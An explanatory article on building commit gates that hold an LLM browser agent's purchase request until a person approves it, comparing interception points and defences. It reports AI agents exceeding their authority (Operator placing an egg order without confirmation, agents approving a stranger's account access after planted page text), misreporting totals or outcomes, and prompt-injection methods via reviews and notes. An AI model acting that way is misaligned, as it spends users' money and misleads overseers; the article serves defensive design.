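# Commit gates for LLM browser agents: blocking a purchase at the network layer until a human approves

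## How a browser agent places an order, and what a commit gate does

A browser agent is a language model that operates web pages for a user. It reads pages, clicks and types until it has finished the task. Examples include OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Some tasks end in a purchase, often in a browser where the user is already signed in to the shop and has a card saved there. A commit gate is code outside the model that stops the agent's order from reaching the shop until a person approves it.

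Suppose a user asks for a coffee maker for at most $50. The agent finds one for $46.00 and puts it in the basket. Delivery costs $4.99 and tax $3.68, so the order comes to $54.67, which is over the limit even though the item's price is under it. An agent that compared the limit only with the price on the product page would place the order, and the user would later find a charge $4.67 over the limit. A commit gate would hold the order while the user checks the total.

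*SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from advisory agents that only make recommendations to fully autonomous agents whose individual transactions nobody oversees. A gated browser agent is close to the survey's "supervised" level, where the agent works within strict limits and people approve the exceptions.

### The agent's loop and the user's session

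The program around the model runs in a loop. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for restricting browser agents, describes the steps. At the start of each turn, the program captures the state of the current tab, for instance as a screenshot and the page's element tree. This tree, the Document Object Model (DOM), is the browser's working copy of the page in memory. MDN's web developer reference, *Document Object Model (DOM)*, explains that every heading, text box and button is a node in the tree, and that a script can change a node or attach code that runs when somebody clicks. The model receives the captured state and returns an action from a fixed set (click, scroll, navigate), along with any details the action needs, such as an element's number. The program executes the action in the browser, and the next turn begins.

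An agent makes a purchase in the same loop as its other steps. *SimGym* (2026), a system that sends simulated shoppers through online stores to test changes to their pages, includes the trace of an agent looking for a premium collectible. The agent puts a $33.18 crystal dragon in the cart and reasons that "proceeding to checkout will fulfill the buying intent". After every step the system checks for endless loops, time limits and errors, but not for whether the buyer wants to spend the money. That is reasonable in a simulation but would not be with a real card. The action itself also reveals little about its effect. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click command may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer.

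The shop attributes the click to the user through the session. When a user signs in, the shop's server replies with a cookie, a small piece of data that contains a session number. The browser returns the cookie with later requests, and the server looks up the number and, if it is still valid, treats the request as coming from that user (MDN, *Using HTTP cookies*). An agent working in the same browser therefore needs no password. Hossen (2026) observes in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that the web application receives an agent's request with a valid session and acts on it. The session also gives the agent the use of the saved card and delivery address, and the authority to order.

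### One purchase, request by request

The browser communicates with the shop's server through HTTP requests. Each request names a method and an address, and may include a body of data. The two methods that matter most here are GET, which retrieves something, and POST, which submits something and often changes what the server has stored. MDN's *HTTP request methods* classifies POST as neither safe nor idempotent, meaning that a POST may do more than read data, and sending it twice may have a further effect, such as ordering a second coffee maker.

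The HTTP/1.0 standard, in the passage reproduced as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, reminds programmers that their software "represents the user". It reserves GET for retrieval so that browsers can present a POST differently and make the user aware of a possibly unsafe action. This safeguard assumes a user is watching the screen, but a browser agent sends the POST without one.

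The coffee maker example uses WooCommerce, a program that runs online shops, because it has public documentation for each request in a purchase. The table assumes that the shop calculates tax from the address and adds delivery in a separate step.

| Step | Request from the browser | Total so far | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the coffee maker in the basket | POST to cart/add-item | $46.00 | Remove the item |
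| Enter the address | POST to cart/update-customer | $49.68 | Change the address |
| Choose delivery | POST to cart/select-shipping-rate | $54.67 | Choose another rate |
| Open the checkout | GET to checkout | $54.67 | Leave; the order remains a draft |
| Press the final button | POST to checkout | $54.67 | Stop the request before it reaches the shop |
| Shop accepts the order and attempts payment | None | $54.67 | Ask the shop to cancel or refund |

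Before delivery is added, the basket is 32 cents under the limit. Delivery takes it over, and the agent may not have chosen the delivery option. WooCommerce's *Tutorial* (2023) shows that the shop selects the first delivery rate by default. In the sample basket in WooCommerce's *Cart API*, the selected rate adds $13.00 to bring the total to $82.56, although free shipping and free local pickup are both available. If the coffee maker's shop also offered free pickup, an agent could exceed the limit just by leaving a paid default selected, when pickup would have kept the total at $49.68.

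The shop creates an order record before anyone has bought anything. According to WooCommerce's *Checkout API*, the GET request that opens the checkout returns a draft order with an order number, the status "checkout-draft" and a blank payment method. A commit gate therefore should not treat an order number as evidence of a purchase.

When the agent clicks the final button, a script on the page gathers the form's contents and the browser sends a POST to the checkout address. This POST is the order request, and its body contains the billing address, delivery address and payment method. When the request arrives, the shop attempts payment and updates its record. In WooCommerce's example, order 146 moves from draft to "on-hold" and the reply reports a successful payment step, although the customer has chosen to pay by cheque. The standard fields of the body don't include the coffee maker or the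 $54.67, because the shop already has both in the stored basket. Meng and colleagues found a similar problem at Amazon, where the total appears only on the page. A gate that inspects only the order request can therefore detect that an order is being placed but can't determine what it costs.

The shop acts on the order request, and the checkout button is only the usual way to send it. WooCommerce's tutorial shows how to place a complete order without the button, using a REST client, a tool for composing requests by hand. The commit point, the last moment at which the purchase can still be withheld, therefore comes after the click and before the shop receives the request. That interval normally lasts a fraction of a second, and a commit gate extends it for as long as a person needs.

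Card payments seem to offer a later chance to stop a purchase, because they can take place in two stages. Authorisation reserves the money on the customer's card, and capture takes it. According to *Place a hold on a payment method*, in Stripe's documentation, a hold for an online card payment usually lasts seven days, and the merchant can cancel before capture. The customer does not control the capture, however, and many shops take the money at once. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* advises shops to leave two-stage payment off unless they have a specific and well-justified need for it. Some payment methods, including the Dutch bank payment iDEAL, do not support it, and with Afterpay the customer pays the first instalment at authorisation. Mao and colleagues list the irreversibility of transactions among the features of finance that research on language-model security tends to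 neglect. "Irreversible" is too strong for a coffee maker, since most shops will take one back, but a user who stops the order before the commit point does not have to rely on the shop's goodwill or a right of return.

### How an unwanted order arises

The $54.67 order can happen without an attacker. The agent compares the item's price with the limit and overlooks delivery and tax. Agents also confuse similar things. In one of Hossen's tests, which concerned account access rather than shopping, the user's task named one account and the page asked for approval of another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the page's account in five runs out of five, and GPT-5.5 did so in none. A shopping agent could pick the wrong size or last year's model in the same way. Page layout can encourage such mistakes. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a proposal for protecting web agents from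 deceptive pages, lists subscriptions, add-ons and data sharing among the commitments an agent can make for its user. It notes that an agent may make them by keeping a preselected option or missing an opt-out before clicking Continue or Checkout. For example, an agent could buy an extended warranty by leaving a preselected box ticked.

An attacker can also steer the agent through text on a page, which is called prompt injection. The model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and it may follow an instruction it finds in the page. The attacker need not control the shop. Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can write only in one part of a trusted site, such as a product review, which anyone can post. A review of the coffee maker might state that the machine works only with a certain $30 descaling kit and that buyers should add the kit before checking out. Such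 a review would not look like an attack. Hossen planted an equally bland note on a test page. It said that work was blocked until somebody cleared an access review, and it recommended the default positive option. The agent had been told only to summarise the page, but in every undefended run of the main evaluation it followed the link and approved a stranger's access to the account.

The user's own request may be the weak point. Hossen asked agents to complete "any pending setup tasks" listed in a guide. One task was to register a web address where the service would send the account's billing events, and the address belonged to an outsider. Registering an address fit the user's request, but the address itself came from the guide. "Order whatever the office kitchen is short of" carries the same risk, because anyone who can write on the kitchen's shared list can influence what the company buys.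 Meng and colleagues treat even "purchase a coffee maker" as too vague, since it names no shop, and their system grants no permissions for it. Many users would find that strictness tiresome. But the less a request specifies, the less there is to compare an order with, and the harder it is to tell whether the agent was attacked or was just doing what the user asked.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it uses one party's authority on another party's instructions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system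 allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records, which the user had no right to touch.

Hossen applies the idea to browser agents, where the session supplies the user's authority, the page supplies the thing to act on, and nothing checks that the two belong together. The usual web defences do not help here. WooCommerce requires a token with each order request, such as a nonce, a one-time number that the shop issues to show that a request is legitimate. These tokens help against requests forged by a hostile site, but an agent submits the genuine form from the shop's own page, so its request includes a valid token whether or not the user wanted the order. Hardy remarked that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Checkout pages similarly worked well enough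 until agents began pressing the button on behalf of the person who pays.

### What the gate does

A commit gate puts the missing check between the agent's decision and the shop's records. It has four jobs.

The gate must recognise the order request among everything else the browser sends. It can't rely on the HTTP method alone. Meng and colleagues show that at Amazon, changing the basket and placing the order are both POST requests, sent to different addresses. The gate is useless if it misses the order request, but if it stopped every POST, it would interrupt the user each time the agent changed a quantity.

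A commit gate must keep the purchase request from reaching the shop while a human decides whether to approve it. It can do this because, whatever the agent clicks, the purchase has to be sent to the shop's server as a request, and code in the browser, on the network or at the shop can stop that request.

The gate must ask a human approver, usually the user. The approver needs to see what the order contains and what it costs, and the gate has to get those facts from the shop's page or basket because the agent's own summary is unreliable. In Hossen's test, one agent wrongly approved access and then reported this as clearing a blocker. An approver who read only that report would have had no reason to object.

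Finally, the gate must release or refuse the request. An approval covers the purchase the approver saw, so if the basket changes in the meantime, the gate has to request approval again. If the approver says no or does not answer, the gate blocks the order. A user shown $54.67 may decide the extra $4.67 does not matter and approve the order, or may refuse, in which case the agent can go back and look for free pickup.

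## Why the rule belongs in code and not in the model's instructions

Instead of building a gate, a developer could tell the model to ask the user before it buys anything. OpenAI gave such an instruction to Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025. Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model ahead of the user's request, told it to ask for final confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects". The prompt gave submitting a purchase as its first example and said that adding an item to a cart needed no confirmation. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison) reproduces the text, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. According to OpenAI (2025), the training data for the version of Operator released in May 2025 also included examples meant to teach the model when to ask for confirmation and when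 to refuse.

The rule is a good one, and a commit gate enforces much the same thing, but as an instruction it works only if the model applies it correctly every time. Before each purchase, the model has to recognise that the next click will place the order, take account of an instruction it may have received dozens of pages earlier, and judge that the user has not already agreed. In the coffee maker example, an agent that overlooks delivery and tax may conclude that the user's original request was sufficient permission. It then clicks the button without asking, and the program around it executes the click like any other.

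A commit gate does not depend on the model's judgement. It inspects what the browser sends, and placing an order requires the same request to the shop whether the model forgot the rule, misapplied it or followed a planted instruction to ignore it.

### A purchase Operator made without asking

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes a purchase that Operator made without his confirmation. He had asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had also signed in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which let it use the cards he had saved there. It first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his phone alerted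 him to the purchase. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 7 February 2025.

The bill came to $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was delivery ($7.99), service fees ($4), a tip ($3), a priority fee ($3) and a bag (25 cents). Operator later reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. So even if Operator had asked first, it might have quoted Fowler the wrong price.

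OpenAI had announced at launch that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order, Futurism reported. It later told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was also examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that other users had missed them. Fowler could not establish the cause, though Operator may have taken his permission to add eggs to a basket as permission to buy them. No attacker was involved, and the task was only a search. A gate on the order request would have held the purchase regardless of why the model made it.

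### What OpenAI's later agents do before a purchase

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025, and trained the new model to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, though OpenAI believes limitations in the test made that figure too low. Before financial transactions, the model asked in 100% of cases.

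That is a strong result for training, but how reliable it is depends on the number of trials, which OpenAI does not give. If a model skips the question with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no skips in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% only when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. A model that skips the question in one purchase out of a hundred could therefore still pass 300 trials without a skip about 5% of the time. The estimate would also hold only for purchases like the ones in the test.

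Trained behaviour also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI tested whether its agents refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. The o3 version of Operator refused in 98% of cases, and the newer ChatGPT agent in 89%. On a different test, of whether the agents ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages, the newer agent scored 95% and the older one 89%. A developer who relies on the model's behaviour has to test it again after every update, while a gate's code stays the same when the model changes.

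Some of ChatGPT agent's safeguards were already in code. The terminal where the model ran programs could send only GET requests, and only to download images and certain datasets, so the model could not have placed an ordinary order from there. In sensitive settings, such as a signed-in email or bank account, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation. For purchases, however, the main safeguard was that the model asked the user first. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry reports that the agent needed the user's input to check out a cart, but that in some cases it could carry on if the user did not answer a request for feedback. A commit gate blocks the purchase if the user does not answer.

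OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has a "cloud browser" on a remote computer. According to OpenAI, an earlier version of the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task stopped if it needed either. The current version can sign in, and OpenAI promises in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT will ask the user in the chat before a booking or payment, even on a website the user has already allowed. OpenAI does not explain there whether the model decides to ask or separate code forces the question.

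OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. As Fortune (2025) described it, ChatGPT suggested products, and the user clicked a "Buy" button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. Because the user placed the order, approval did not depend on the model following an instruction to ask for it.

| Safeguard | What makes it take effect |
|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent ask before a purchase | The model's judgement |
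| ChatGPT agent's terminal sends only certain GET requests | Code |
| Watch mode pauses ChatGPT agent when the user leaves | Code, once watch mode is on |
| The cloud browser hides passwords from the model | Code, which sends them from a secure form straight to the remote browser |
| The cloud browser asks before a payment | OpenAI does not specify |
| Instant Checkout waits for the user to press "Buy" | The user's own click |

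Anyone evaluating a product with a confirmation window should find out what happens when the model doesn't request confirmation. If the window opens only at the model's request, the purchase will go through without human approval.

### The same rule as text and as code

Hossen tested one rule both in code and in the model's instructions. The rule allowed the agent to grant access or register an address only if the user's own task called for it. The two scenarios were those described earlier, approving a stranger's access to an account and registering a web address to receive billing events (a webhook). The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and the websites were on a server Hossen had set up for the experiment.

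Without a defence, agents that read the planted notes completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs (53 approvals and 20 registrations). When the notes were harmless, agents completed it in none of 92 runs. Warnings on the approval screen did not prevent the approvals. In all 53, the screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", and in 10 it also displayed an instruction to review the details before approving.

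Hossen then added the rule to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt, stating that only the user's original task could authorise an approval or a change of access, and that text on web pages was untrusted. Hossen also instructed the model to refuse unrelated approvals and finish the rest of the task. The agent still approved the stranger's access in 7 of 10 runs, and 1 of 10 legitimate approvals failed to complete. With so few runs, the true rate of successful attacks could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Hossen did not test the instruction on GPT-5.5.

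The instruction did much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 attack in 10 succeeded. Those pages labelled the parties' roles and used the standard vocabulary of access requests, and Hossen suspects that the model was responding to these cues. A developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have thought the instruction worked well. On a shop's website, an instruction about "purchases" may likewise work at a button marked "Place order" but fail at one marked "Continue".

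Hossen implemented the rule in code as what the paper calls an authority envelope gate. The envelope is the exact set of actions that the user's task authorises. For an access grant, it specifies the application, the account and the extent of the access; for a webhook, it specifies the address. A task that asks only for a summary has an empty envelope. The service receives the envelope before the agent opens its first page, so text on a page cannot change the envelope, even if it changes what the agent sends. The service compares each incoming request with the envelope and rejects any that does not match.

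The agents were just as easy to mislead with the gate as before. They sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs. Some tried again, and the service rejected all 103 requests. In another 73 runs the user's task named the action, and the gate let it complete every time. When the task and the page named different accounts, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 13 requests for the wrong one, and the gate stopped them all. The precision of such a gate depends on its envelope. An envelope that named only the application would have let those 13 requests through.

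The gate did not stop the agents from passing on the attacker's advice. In 49 of the 53 gated runs that involved an approval, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access request. In two others, it wrongly reported that the access had been approved. A user who followed the advice would have done by hand what the gate had just prevented. An agent whose order the gate refused could similarly tell the user to buy the coffee maker with the $30 descaling kit. Hossen therefore recommends that the user hear of the decision directly rather than through the agent's summary.

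Hossen's agents did not buy anything, so 73 out of 73 does not estimate how often an agent would make an unwanted purchase. Shop pages are different, and some developers train their models specifically to ask before payments. The mechanism still applies to purchases because an order, like an access grant, takes a single request sent with the user's authority. A check on that request works regardless of why the model sent it.

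The envelope is harder to apply to purchases. Hossen's legitimate tasks named the exact action in advance, but a user who asks for a coffee maker for at most $50 leaves the choice of machine to the agent. Code can compare the total with $50, but it can't determine from the request which machine the user would be happy with. Hossen's program for reading envelopes from tasks also recognised only two forms of request and returned an empty envelope for everything else. A commit gate avoids these problems by showing the user the finished order for approval.

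### Prompts, detectors and monitors compared

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared a wider range of defences. The study gave 13 tasks, none involving shopping, to two small models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models used software tools to handle email, files, databases and industrial settings, and some of the material they read contained planted instructions. For each defence, each model went through 156 attacks and 78 ordinary tasks.

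Three of the defences relied on a model. The first was a written instruction. The second added spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. The third combined spotlighting with a detector, which was the same model with a separate prompt to classify text as an attack or not.

The other defences were monitors, programs that check each action before it happens. The simplest allowed only certain tools. A stricter one also checked each action's details, such as the recipient of an email, and looked for known tricks. The strictest, the task-bound monitor, allowed only what the task required and restricted what the agent could do with confidential data.

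| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (1.5B / 7B) | Ordinary tasks completed (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Written instruction | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Instruction and spotlighting | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Stricter checks on details | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
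| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

The written instruction made no measurable difference to the smaller model. It helped the larger one, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that, with the instruction as the only defense, an attacker who made ten attempts with the most effective kind of attack would have a 91% chance of succeeding on the smaller model and 85% on the larger.

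With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacks and the larger in 84%. The monitor let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. All 14 came from the same task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker wanted a false statement in it. The monitor could check that the agent was allowed to write the report but not that the report was true. A spending limit has the same weakness, since it would not stop a fake review from steering the agent to a bad $45 coffee maker.

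The monitor also helped when nobody was attacking. Without it, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of ordinary tasks. The monitor blocked all of these actions, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed rose from 50% to 71%.

These results somewhat overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. Its permissions matched the experimenters' own definition of an authorised action, so it was bound to do well on most of the attacks. Developers of real systems have to write their own permissions and may get them wrong. The quality of the code also matters. Aljumaily and colleagues identified 33 variants of their attacks that would work if nothing stopped them. The list of allowed tools would admit 27 of these, a naive check on details 18, the stricter check 6 and the task-bound monitor 1.

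The detector's results are evidence against relying on code alone. On the larger model, spotlighting and the detector together stopped all 156 attacks, and the model completed every ordinary task. The task-bound monitor let 7.7% of attacks through, so the detector was the better choice for that model and those attacks. This result also contradicts the paper's own simulation, in which a persistent attacker eventually defeated every defence of this type.

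But nobody adapted the attacks to get past the detector. The detector is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 recent defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. The detector was also much less useful on the smaller model, where 10% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 37% of ordinary tasks.

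A detector that looks for attacks also doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes. With spotlighting and the detector running, the smaller model still took unauthorised actions in 31% of ordinary tasks. Fowler's egg order involved no planted text for a detector to find, and neither would a coffee maker order where the agent overlooked delivery.

### What the model can do that the gate can't

A model can catch details that no rule covers. Fowler also asked Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan. It first misread a $13 saving as a price of $13 a month. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, it gave the correct total and found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. A gate that only compared the first bill with a spending limit would have missed the increase. In Hossen's experiment, GPT-5.5 detected that the screen named a different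 account from the one in its task, and it explained why it had not approved the request.

A model can also handle unfamiliar shops. It may detect from the text around a button that the next click will charge the user's card, even if the gate has no rule for that site's order requests. The gate might then miss the order or have to block every request that could be one.

Models are also becoming more reliable. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to the developer site Tenten. Adding a safeguard called Auto-Review reduced the figures to 4.3% and 1.8%. The test covered more than purchases, however, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

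It makes sense to use both. When Aljumaily and colleagues combined the task-bound monitor with spotlighting and the detector, no attack succeeded on either model. The combination did not reduce the larger model's completion rate on ordinary tasks, but the smaller model's rate fell from 71% with the monitor alone to 44%, so a weak detector can do more harm than good.

For the coffee maker, the model's job is to add up the full price, look for free pickup and ignore the review that recommends the descaling kit. If it does this well, the user gets a sensible order to approve and has fewer bad ones to refuse. This matters because people who approve many requests get tired, though Aljumaily and colleagues studied this effect only in simulation. If the model follows the review and adds the kit, the order comes to $87.07 at the same tax rate and delivery charge, and the gate shows the user that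 total before the shop receives the order.

The gate provides this protection only if it works independently of the model. Suppose the agent labelled each of its actions and the gate checked only those labelled "purchase". If planted text then convinced the model that the last click only confirmed an address, both safeguards would fail at once.

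## Choosing where to intercept the purchase

A gate can intercept the purchase at the agent's click command, at the button in the page, at the order request inside the browser, or at a proxy, a server that some networks use to relay traffic. The choice affects what the gate can read, whether it can wait for a person to approve, and who can install it.

### The click command

The earliest interception point is inside the agent's program, after the model has chosen an action and before the program executes it. The program can easily hold the click until the approver answers, because it has not yet sent a request that could time out. Only the agent's developer can add such a check.

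It is hard to know which clicks to hold. Meng and colleagues imagine a rule that lets an agent click only at the point (246, 1023). The rule is useless because what lies at that point depends on the website, the state of the page and the screen's resolution. It might be "Place order" in one window and "Edit basket" in a narrower one. The user's rule is about purchases, but the gate has only coordinates to apply it to, a problem security researchers call the semantic gap.

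The program can narrow the gap by looking up which element is under the pointer. But an agent can often get the same result another way. Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent off Hacker News by blocking its command for opening an address directly, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Similarly, an agent barred from clicking "Place order" could press Enter in the checkout form or find a "Buy now" button that skips the basket. An attacker's page can also change between the check and the click, so that the agent clicks a different button from the one the gate examined.

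### The button in the page

A browser extension can add a script to the shop's page that intercepts clicks on the final button. When the agent clicks, the script cancels the click, shows the order to the user and repeats the click if the user agrees. Any user can install such an extension, and its script can read the whole page, including the delivery charge and the $54.67 total.

Code attached to a shop's purchase button runs only if the purchase goes through that button. If the page replaces the button with a new copy, the attached code may disappear with the old one. A script on the page can also submit a form directly, without a click or the submit event that browsers normally fire. Express payment buttons often sit in a frame belonging to the payment company, which is a separate document and needs its own copy of the gate's script. A gate can read the order details from the page, but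 it can't reliably block the order there.

### Whether the request is clearer than the click

Whichever route the agent takes to the purchase, the resulting request tends to identify the operation, which is why Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE to intercept requests. In their example, a POST to a GitLab address ending in "user_settings/ssh_keys" adds a login key to the user's account regardless of what the user clicked. The equivalent in the coffee maker example is the POST to "checkout".

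Some requests are as hard to interpret as clicks. On websites that use GraphQL, a language for querying a server, many operations can share one address, and only the body of the request shows which one the browser is requesting. OpenShell, software that confines agents to a sandbox (a restricted environment on a computer), can read the body and apply rules based on the operation's type and name, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. This doesn't work when the browser sends only a hash, a short code for a query stored on the server, because the hash alone doesn't show whether the query places an order. OpenShell refuses such requests by default. To allow them, an operator must supply a list of hashes and what each one stands for.

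WebSockets pose a similar problem. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so the browser and server can exchange messages, typically for live updates. Meng and colleagues note that these messages often use proprietary or binary formats, and leave intercepting them to future work. If a shop accepted orders this way, the button's label would be a better clue to a purchase than the message.

The order request also often lacks the price, as at Amazon and in WooCommerce's standard fields. A gate that intercepts the request then has to get the total from somewhere else, sometimes before the order is sent. At Amazon, the browser discards the checkout page before it sends the order request, so Meng and colleagues' extension records the total in advance.

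At most shops, it is better to stop a purchase at the network request than at the click, because a gate on the request has to recognise only one kind of message rather than every possible sequence of clicks. The gate works best alongside a script that reads the page.

### Blocking and pausing requests in Chrome

A Chrome extension can stop a request through three interfaces, but only the debugger interface can hold one for as long as a person needs to decide.

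With declarativeNetRequest, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules and Chrome applies them. According to Chrome for Developers' *chrome.declarativeNetRequest*, a rule can block a request, redirect it, allow it or change its headers, but can't pause it. Rules can match the address, the method and the tab, but not the body. An extension could block all orders from the agent's tab, ask the user, and lift the rule after an approval so the agent can press the order button again. But while the rule was lifted, an order for a different basket would also get through.

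The webRequest interface lets an extension run its own code on each request before the browser connects to the shop, and that code can read the body and cancel the request. But under Manifest V3, the current extension format, Chrome lets only extensions installed by policy block requests this way (Chrome for Developers, *chrome.webRequest*). In *Web request blocking support* (Sheraz, 2022), a thread on Google's extensions forum, Simeon Vincent of the Chrome team named the two settings an administrator can use to install an extension by policy, ExtensionInstallForcelist and ExtensionSettings.

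Even on a managed machine, an extension can't use webRequest to hold a request until the approver answers. Chrome holds the request only while the extension's code is running, and the code has to return its decision without waiting for anyone, except when the request requires the user to log in. A gate can work around this by cancelling the first attempt, asking the approver, and allowing a second attempt if the answer is yes. If the gate's code crashes while examining a request, Chrome sends the request anyway. The gate should fail closed, meaning it refuses the order when something goes wrong, so its code has to catch every error and cancel the request.

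The debugger interface gives an extension access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a set of commands for inspecting and controlling the browser. The commands documented in Chrome DevTools' *Fetch Domain* can pause requests. The gate sends Fetch.enable with a pattern for the addresses to intercept. When a request matches, Chrome pauses it and sends the gate a requestPaused event with the request's identifier and details. The request stays paused until the gate responds with one of three commands: continueRequest sends it, failRequest makes it fail, and fulfillRequest gives the page a reply from the gate without contacting the shop.

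For the coffee maker, the gate would use a pattern that matches requests to "checkout". Patterns can't filter by method, so Chrome would pause both the GET that opens the checkout and the POST that places the order. The gate would continue the GET immediately and hold the POST while the user reviewed the $54.67 purchase. continueRequest also lets the gate change the address, method or body, but a purchase gate has no reason to do so.

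Chrome for Developers' *chrome.debugger* explains that Chrome may treat a frame from another site as a separate target, so an extension attached to a tab may have to attach to that frame as well. Chrome can attach the extension automatically to frames directly inside the page, but not to frames inside those frames. A payment form two levels down could therefore send a request that the gate never receives. The debugging session also ends if somebody opens Chrome's developer tools on the tab, so the gate has to stop the agent when the session ends.

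Any Chrome user can install an extension with this access. Chrome for Developers' *Permissions* lists the warnings that the user has to accept, one of which is "Read and change all your data on all websites". That warning is accurate, and users have good reason to hesitate, because a dishonest or compromised gate could do more damage than an unwanted purchase. The warning for declarativeNetRequest is milder, "Block content on any page".

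Firefox lets an ordinary extension hold a request by returning a promise, a placeholder for a decision that it will supply later, according to MDN's *webRequest.onBeforeSendHeaders*. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer who liked the idea wrote that Chrome had always avoided it for fear that extensions "could block requests forever". A commit gate needs to hold a request for at least a few minutes. According to the documentation of Extension.js, a framework for building extensions, Firefox still supports blocking under Manifest V3, but users grant access to websites separately, after installation. Until they do, the gate can't protect purchases on those sites.

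### Pausing requests from the agent's program

A developer who writes the agent doesn't need an extension. Many agents control the browser through an automation library such as Playwright or Puppeteer, and both can intercept requests. In Puppeteer, once a program turns interception on, every request stalls until the program continues it, answers it or aborts it (Puppeteer's *Request Interception*).

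In Playwright, the developer registers a handler, called a route, for requests to certain addresses. Playwright's *Network* explains that routes sit between the page and the browser's network code. The handler can wait for the approver's decision and then continue or abort the request. A route on the browser context, the session that the agent's tabs share, also covers pop-up windows.

When several handlers match a request, Playwright runs the most recently registered one first. Playwright's *Route* warns that a handler that calls route.continue() sends the request immediately, without running the others. Suppose a developer sets up a purchase gate and later adds a handler that changes a header on every request and then continues it. The new handler would send the order without running the gate. To avoid this, the new handler should call route.fallback(), which passes the request to the next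 handler.

Redirects can also get past a route, because Playwright runs the handler only on the original request. If a shop's form goes to one address and is redirected to another that places the order, a gate registered only for the second address would miss it. The Fetch domain reports redirected requests separately, so a gate that uses the DevTools Protocol directly could still pause the order.

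A route on a single page may miss requests sent by service workers, which are scripts that a website installs in the browser to handle its requests. Playwright's *Service Workers* shows that a route on the browser context receives these requests in Chromium-based browsers. A developer can also block service workers, but should then check that the shop still works.

### A gate built into the browser

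A browser's maker can put the gate in the browser itself. The gate could then read the page, hold the request and display the approval screen in a part of the window that websites can't alter. Meng and colleagues consider this the strongest form of interception because, unlike an extension, it doesn't depend on other extensions leaving the request alone. Anyone else would have to maintain a modified copy of the browser and update it with every security fix. That is much less of an obstacle for companies that already make a browser for their agent, such as OpenAI with Atlas and Perplexity with Comet.

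### What a proxy can read

A proxy or firewall works outside the browser, so it can cover several programs at once and an agent can't disable it by changing a browser setting. Meng and colleagues point out that such blocking is authoritative but usually coarse, and may affect unrelated traffic. For instance, if the user and the agent share a browser, a proxy may be unable to distinguish the agent's orders from the user's, while an extension can check which tab sent the request.

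Almost all shops encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. A proxy that only relays the encrypted connection can usually read the shop's host name and port, but not the request's method, the rest of its URL or its body, so adding the coffee maker to the basket and paying for it both look like encrypted data going to the same place.

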